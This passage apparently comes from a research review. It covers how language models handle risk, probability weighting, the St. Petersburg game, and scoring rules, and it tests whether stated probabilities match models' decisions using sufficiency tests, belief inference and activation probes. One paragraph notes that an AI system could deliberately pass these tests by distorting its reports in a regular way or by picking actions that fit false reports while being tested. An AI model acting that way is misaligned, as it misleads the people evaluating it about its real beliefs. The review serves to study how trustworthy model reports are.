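Every model was risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility $\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in per cent. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the fitted utility equals that of a sure return of about 7% for Qwen 3 8B and a sure loss of about 1.4% for Ministral 3 8B. The formula is the expected value of a quadratic utility function, so the fit assumes expected utility and doesn't test it.

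### Expected value, near-ties and probability weighting

Newer models are close to risk-neutral when one option is clearly better. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) records how often models gambled when the gamble's expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the sure option:

| Model | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
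| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

When the gamble and the sure option had equal expected values, every model except GPT-4o mini tended to choose the sure option. Some of these gambles involved losses, so this preference could reflect loss aversion rather than general risk aversion. It also varied with the procedure; in another condition of the same study, for example, GPT-5-nano chose the gamble in 44% of ties.

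For scoring rules, choices between gambles of nearly equal value matter most, because a small misreport worsens the expected Brier score only slightly. A model that always takes a clearly better gamble could still report a probability ten percentage points away from its real one.

*Sparks of Rationality* tested for probability weighting in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, by varying the size of a prize, the chance of winning it and a sure alternative. With reasoning on, the model switched from the sure amount to the gamble very close to the point where their expected values were equal. The fitted weighting and utility functions were both nearly straight lines.

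Choices between a sure amount and a chance at a single prize can't fully separate the utility function from the probability weighting function. Suppose a forecaster has utility $\sqrt{x}$ and weights a probability $p$ as $\sqrt{p}$. It values a chance $p$ of a prize $G$ at $\sqrt{p}\sqrt{G}$, which is also the utility of a sure $pG$, so it looks risk-neutral. But if it is rank-dependent and is paid by the Brier score, it will report about 0.66 or 0.34 when it believes the probability is 0.5. The two functions are unlikely to cancel this exactly, and gambles with two different positive prizes could rule it out.

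*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models followed expected value almost completely when they reasoned step by step. Without reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits weighting functions to models' choices, also contrasts reasoning models with conversational ones.

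Fitted parameters can also reflect reading errors. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o often misread the size of sure amounts when a gamble's expected value was negative. A curve fitted to such answers could suggest loss aversion when the model has only misread the numbers.

A model that bets heavily may be maximising expected winnings rather than seeking risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a betting task in which a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, six to nine of which were the same colour. Two models staked around 90% at all odds, which the study interprets as the strongest risk-taking. But the majority colour always had better than even odds, so someone maximising expected winnings would also have staked as much as possible.

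### The St. Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play a coin-tossing game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 dollar to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. People usually offer only small amounts to play.

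Depending on the sampling temperature, 25 or 26 of the 28 models also gave finite bids, with a median of 20 or 10 dollars. When the game stopped after 20 tosses and paid $2^{20}$ dollars if all of them were tails, most models bid exactly the expected payment of 21 dollars.

These bids conflict. The two games pay the same unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, in which case the original pays at least twice as much. Anyone who prefers more money should therefore bid at least as much for the original, yet many models must have bid less. No increasing utility function or weighting function can explain this. When the models had to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids, so they weren't simply unaware that the expectation is infinite.

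A likely explanation is that the models recall a familiar answer to the original game but calculate an answer to the shortened one. Huang and colleagues do not identify the cause, and most of the models ran with reasoning disabled.

### The missing test of reduction

The shortened game suggests that models can multiply probabilities through several stages, but it doesn't test reduction, because it didn't include the equivalent one-stage gamble. Mazeika and colleagues used only one-stage gambles, so a model could value all of them at their expected utility and still undervalue any gamble with a second draw.

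Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting point leads to different endings with stated probabilities, for example a 70% chance of a good ending from one starting point and 20% from another. Each scenario again involves only one draw. In larger models, the value assigned to a starting point was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its endings. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely, so the values may have depended more on background knowledge about work and promotions than on the stated chances.

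A proper test could offer a model a game in which a fair coin decides whether it gets a ticket with a 90% chance of a prize or one with a 10% chance. The experimenter would look for the single ticket that the model considers as good as the game. For a model that obeys reduction, that ticket has a 50% chance. For the forecaster who values a chance $c$ at $\sqrt{c}$, it has a 40% chance. Repeating the test with the overall 50% chance shown would help separate bad arithmetic from a dislike of the second stage, as the calculator did for the students in Pittsburgh. The experimenter should also vary the numbers, swap the order of the options, and run the model with and without reasoning.

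### Copying, wording and imaginary money

Models' training data includes famous gambles and the usual answers to them, so their choices may be copied. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) traces decision biases in models to mimicry. In one of its designs, models were shown how most people in an experiment had chosen among several lotteries before choosing themselves. The St. Petersburg bids give this objection some support, but it is weaker against the results on expected value, which cover many combinations of amounts and probabilities. Expected value describes the effective preferences of a model that applies the formula consistently, even one that learned it from textbooks.

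Wording affects some measurements more than others. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels and added typing errors, but these checks covered preferences among outcomes, not the test on gambles. When Buchanan and Foster reworded their prompt in two ways, Qwen 3 14B's transitivity stayed above 0.96, but its irrelevant-alternatives index rose from 0.32 to 0.45 with one rewording and 0.48 with the other. In the St. Petersburg study, adding the words "Imagine you are a human" changed 54 of 140 bids at temperature zero.

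The money in these tests is imaginary, and models can recognize this. When *Sparks of Rationality* offered Qwen3-4B a choice between 20 and 30 dollars, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the 30 dollars. The choices therefore show little about how a model would treat a reward that it expected to change its parameters. They are better evidence about how it would treat points described in a prompt, which are also imaginary.

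### Steering a model's attitude to risk

Developers and users can change how a model treats risk. *Sparks of Rationality* prompted Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, and the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When the prompt described an angry person, it gambled more, even when the gamble had the lower expected value. The paper also added vectors for these emotions to the model's activations, which usually produced smaller, more gradual changes. Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly.

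In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built a vector from the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model made 3,000 choices between gambles over 0, 50 and 100 dollars, and the gamble it chose in each round was paired with a new random one in the next. The surviving gambles gave a map of the model's preferences, and a regression found the activations that predicted those preferences. Adding the vector made the model more willing to take risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The same kind of map could also test the independence axiom, because under expected utility the lines joining equally attractive gambles on the map are straight and parallel.

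Fine-tuning can set the attitude more precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards $\beta$ values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimated values were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

### A scoring rule in a prompt

If a prompt offers the Brier score in points and the model reasons before it answers, the evidence suggests that its reports are distorted little, apart from some shading between nearly tied ones. A model that answers immediately may shade its reports more, by an amount that depends on the stakes. If Ministral 3 8B valued Brier payments as it values portfolio returns and believed an event had probability 0.8, it would report about 0.78 if the top payment were 10 percentage points of return, and about 0.64 if it were 40. A model playing a frightened person who always takes the sure option would report 0.5.

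Paying in chances of a prize is harder to recommend for a prompt until someone has tested reduction in models.

A designer can check for distortion without knowing the model's belief by asking the same question under two proper rules, the plain Brier payment and the same payment plus a bonus of 1 if the event happens. A risk-neutral forecaster gives the same report under both. The forecaster with utility $-e^{-2z}$ and a belief of 0.8 reports 0.67 under the plain rule and about 0.42 with the bonus. If a model's two reports match, risk aversion probably isn't distorting them, though they would also match if the model ignored the payments.

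## Whether stated probabilities match the decisions models make

A model that chooses sensibly between gambles may still act on a different probability from the one it states. Sun and colleagues checked for this by telling models the penalty for each mistake, so that every decision implied a range of beliefs. That inference fails if the model doesn't adopt those penalties as its own. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs no assumption about what the model values.

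### Decisions that contain extra information

Suppose a model reads short descriptions of patients, for example a man aged 50 to 69 in an inpatient ward with one abnormal ECG reading. In one conversation it states the probability that the patient has structural heart disease. In another it reads the same description and decides whether to diagnose the disease. It states a probability of 30% for 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them.

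Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them. If it acts on the stated 30%, its decisions may vary at random, but the disease should be about equally common in the 40 patients it diagnosed and the 60 it didn't. If instead 18 of the 40 (45%) and 12 of the 60 (20%) are ill, the model must have used information about risk that its report left out. The test doesn't require the rate in either group to be 30%, because the model's real probability can be wrong.

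Yamin and colleagues call a report *sufficient* if the action tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the stated probability. They prove that honest reports are sufficient for any model that picks its action probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,U_a(p) - C(q).$$

$U_a(p)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ at belief $p$, and $C$ is a convex penalty that allows for imperfect choices. One version of $C$ makes better actions more likely without making them certain. Another penalizes departures from a default pattern of choices. In every version, the patient's description affects the choice only through $p$.

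Sufficiency is a weak requirement on its own, because a model that states random numbers and acts at random also meets it. The stated probability must also be *action-guiding*, meaning that choices shift consistently as it rises. If the model can only answer "disease" or "no disease", it should answer "disease" more often as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, so their test gives each action a number for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average of this number over the model's choices should rise with the stated probability. Nobody knows the model's utilities, so a program searches for the numbers that fit best, and the model fails only if none work. This makes the test lenient, because the search can give "no disease" the highest number, and a model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability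 rose would then pass.

Such data can test only these two conditions. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both hold, some near-rational agent that really held the stated beliefs would have produced the same reports, actions and outcomes.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used hospital records on structural heart disease, survey data on diabetes, and two probability models of fever and infant crying built by a pediatrician. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

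A statistical test rejected sufficiency for all 16 pairs of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from the probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the mean squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
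|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Infant crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

The gain was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 pairs. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is fair for fever and diabetes but not for heart disease. The percentage can also be small when the difference between patients is large. In the example with 100 patients, knowing the action would reduce the squared error by only 7%, although the disease is more than twice as common among the patients the model diagnosed as among the others.

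A model can fail the sufficiency test just by reporting imprecisely. Suppose it believes that half of a group of patients have a 20% risk and the other half a 40% risk, but it states 30% for all of them and diagnoses only the second half. If those beliefs are accurate, taking the model's action into account reduces the prediction error by about 5%, close to the averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Errors of ten points are realistic, because the stated probabilities varied by roughly that much between repetitions. On the heart task, though, the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 varied by only six to eight points, which is probably too little to explain reductions of 10% to 22%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't make them sufficient.

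The results fit the action-guiding condition better. Nine model-task pairs clearly met it, and six were compatible with choices that stay level over part of the range. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it, by a small margin.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks at each possible value of an unknown attribute, weighted by the probability the model gives that value. The models' probabilities usually missed this equality by much more than those of a standard statistical program, and no model was consistently best. A probability can guide decisions fairly well and still be inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

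### Distorted reports that pass

A model can meet both conditions and still misreport its beliefs in a regular way. A model that always stated half its real probability would meet both, because each report would still correspond to exactly one belief and higher reports would still mean higher beliefs. The risk-averse forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.67 under the Brier score would meet them for the same reason.

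Such reports pass the test because it allows the model to have any utility function. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease only when its probability for the disease is at least 0.8, which makes sense if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case. If it reports 0.67 when its real probability is 0.8, it looks exactly like an honest model that considers a false alarm twice as bad as a missed case. We can't tell from the data which description is right.

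Information lost from the report is easier to detect. The rank-dependent forecaster reports 0.5 whether it believes the probability is 0.36 or 0.64. If it acts on one belief but not the other, its decisions will predict the outcome better than its report does.

Passing also doesn't show that a model follows expected utility theory. Yamin and colleagues prove that honest reports are sufficient even if the model weights probabilities unevenly or weighs losses more heavily than gains, as in prospect theory, provided the patient affects its evaluation of each action only through its belief. For a choice between two actions, an increasing weighting function should also leave the report action-guiding. A failure therefore can't be blamed on such preferences, whatever the results of the axiom tests.

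Deliberate misreporting can also pass Yamin and colleagues' tests, as they acknowledge. A system could hide its belief by distorting its reports in a regular way, or by choosing actions that fit its false reports while it is being tested.

An honest model can also fail the test if its preferences depend on the patient. Suppose it diagnoses older patients more readily because it considers missed cases worse for them. Since older patients are more often ill, its decisions would help predict illness even after accounting for its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues assume that models have no such preferences, and count anything in the model's behaviour that predicts the outcome as part of its belief. Without that restriction, some utility function could explain any pattern of choices.

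### One belief behind sixteen answers

If reports are imprecise, a single stated probability measures the belief behind it imperfectly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore inferred the belief from many answers at once. They asked nine models 16 questions per case, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

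One question asked for a numerical probability, and two asked for a likelihood in words or a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a single hidden belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The stated probability equals $z$ on average, with some random error, and the log odds of taking action $j$ are

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

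They fitted these curves on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves didn't improve them. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves in two domains and applied them to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable.

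For the best models, the numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. This is good evidence that these models' stated probabilities contain most of the information that guides their decisions, at least in one-step problems like these. Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test with the inferred belief in place of the stated one and found only small violations for capable models. This version is easier to pass because the inferred belief already draws on the decision being tested.

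A further experiment suggests why a model's stated probability and its decision can differ even when both reflect its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore reach somewhat different beliefs when a researcher asks for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another.

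### Thresholds, costs and bets

Smolin and Wilder also wrote decision questions in matched sets of three, which give some information about the scale of the beliefs. For kidney disease, they told the model in one question to screen if the probability was at least 5%, and in another that missing a case is 19 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, they offered a bet that gains 19 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A model that maximises expected points should switch to screening or betting at a belief of 5% in all three. Other sets had thresholds of 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

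GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, switched decisions close to the instructed thresholds, and the wording made little difference. Qwen3 32B followed the thresholds less well, Gemma 3 4B less well still, and the switching points of both changed with the wording. Models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another form.

Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet. Overweighting small chances would increase willingness to bet. With linear utility and the Tversky–Kahneman weights, a person would accept the 19-to-1 bet even when they believed their chance of winning was below 1%.

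A weaker model can become steadily more likely to act as its inferred belief rises, but switch to acting at the wrong level of belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has degrees of belief but doesn't hold them as probabilities. Every threshold was one third or lower, so the results don't show how well models decide whether to take actions that require near certainty.

### Betting against a stated probability

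Older models did much worse when they had to compare their belief with a market price. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. It then gave each model $100, the market's probability and a utility function to maximise.

If a model believes an event has a 60% chance and the market price implies 80%, it should bet against the event. No model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models mostly bet on the opposite side. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin at the same kind of prices, so they could do the calculation when the probability was obvious. Seeing the market's probability may have changed their beliefs, but a model that moves only part of the way from 60%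 to 80% should still bet against the event. Some models may have bet on the outcome they thought more likely and ignored the price.

This experiment depends on the model adopting the stated utility, but two others by Pal and colleagues don't. In one, the model could use a search tool if it was unsure of an answer. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search and give in more often when its confidence is low. Most models showed this pattern only moderately. Searching was almost unrelated to Mistral's stated confidence and to Llama's token probabilities.

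Calibration poorly predicted which models would be consistent. Across the experiments, its average rank correlation with consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance, though both figures are imprecise with only seven models. Pal and colleagues suspect that the inconsistency comes partly from the methods of measuring confidence and partly from the models, which may have no fixed confidence that governs all their actions.

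### Naming the score in the prompt

Experimenters who pay people can reasonably assume that people prefer more money. A model gets nothing for scoring well under a rule stated in its prompt, and Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming a utility partly because it is hard to give a model a credible incentive through a prompt. They tested the effect of stating a scoring rule by telling models that their loss would be the squared error of their answers and asking for their best estimate.

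For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the typical change in the stated probability was 0.07 to 0.11, about the same as the standard deviation between repetitions of the ordinary prompt. By this measure, two independent answers to the same prompt differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, so there is no sign that the scoring rule had an effect. For Llama, the change was 0.22 and the standard deviation was 0.10. The measure doesn't show whether Llama's reports moved towards one half, as they would under risk aversion, or in another direction.

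If naming a scoring rule in the prompt doesn't change the probability a model reports, the model may have already been honest, or it may have ignored the rule. A prompt that names absolute error as the loss would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that minimised it would report a probability of 0 or 1. Yamin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, but their comparison covers only squared error.

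Experiments that penalize wrong answers give clearer evidence that models can ignore a payoff. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty isn't evidence about the answer. But the models also kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was high.

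On the hard test Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, and it made the best choice given its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Letting a program decide from the stated confidence would have cut the model's average loss by more than 80%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues mostly tested models that were older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra, which followed the thresholds set by Smolin and Wilder. The tasks also differed. Training may give models a habit of answering questions that is too strong for a penalty in the prompt to overcome, while they have no such habit when deciding whether to screen a patient. Either way, a designer should check that a model's choices respond to a payoff before interpreting its reports as responses to that payoff.

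### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can compare its stated probability with the internal signals that come before it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question, rated its confidence, and only then was told that it could show the answer to a user or withdraw it.

Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, after a temperature adjustment, predicted both about equally well in most tests. This pattern could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, even when the estimate is honest. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities.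 The remainder still predicted the choice but was almost unrelated to correctness.

These results partly support using stated confidence as a measure of belief, even though token probabilities were a better guide to the truth. Evidence from activations also suggests that stated confidence is linked to action. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found a direction specific to stated confidence, and shifting the activations along it changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

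Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for separate signals of accuracy and stated confidence in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They could read both from the models' activations with linear probes, but the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. Shifting Mistral 7B's activations along the confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. This shows that something other than the accuracy signal can control the stated number, but the two signals may still be related, since probes with perpendicular weights can make correlated predictions when the activations they read vary together.

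In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probability only because its probabilities were better scaled, since the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well. Removing a news article from the prompt or adding a misleading one moved the two in the same direction 84% of the time. In 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly changed the stated probability, the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary sampling variation. The probe was therefore a better guide than the reasoning to what had influenced the stated probability.

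A probe's output isn't necessarily the model's belief, and it can change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer and did not retrain it as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept. To show that a model acts on an internal probability, researchers would have to change that signal and check whether the model's decisions, as well as its stated probability, change as the new internal probability implies.
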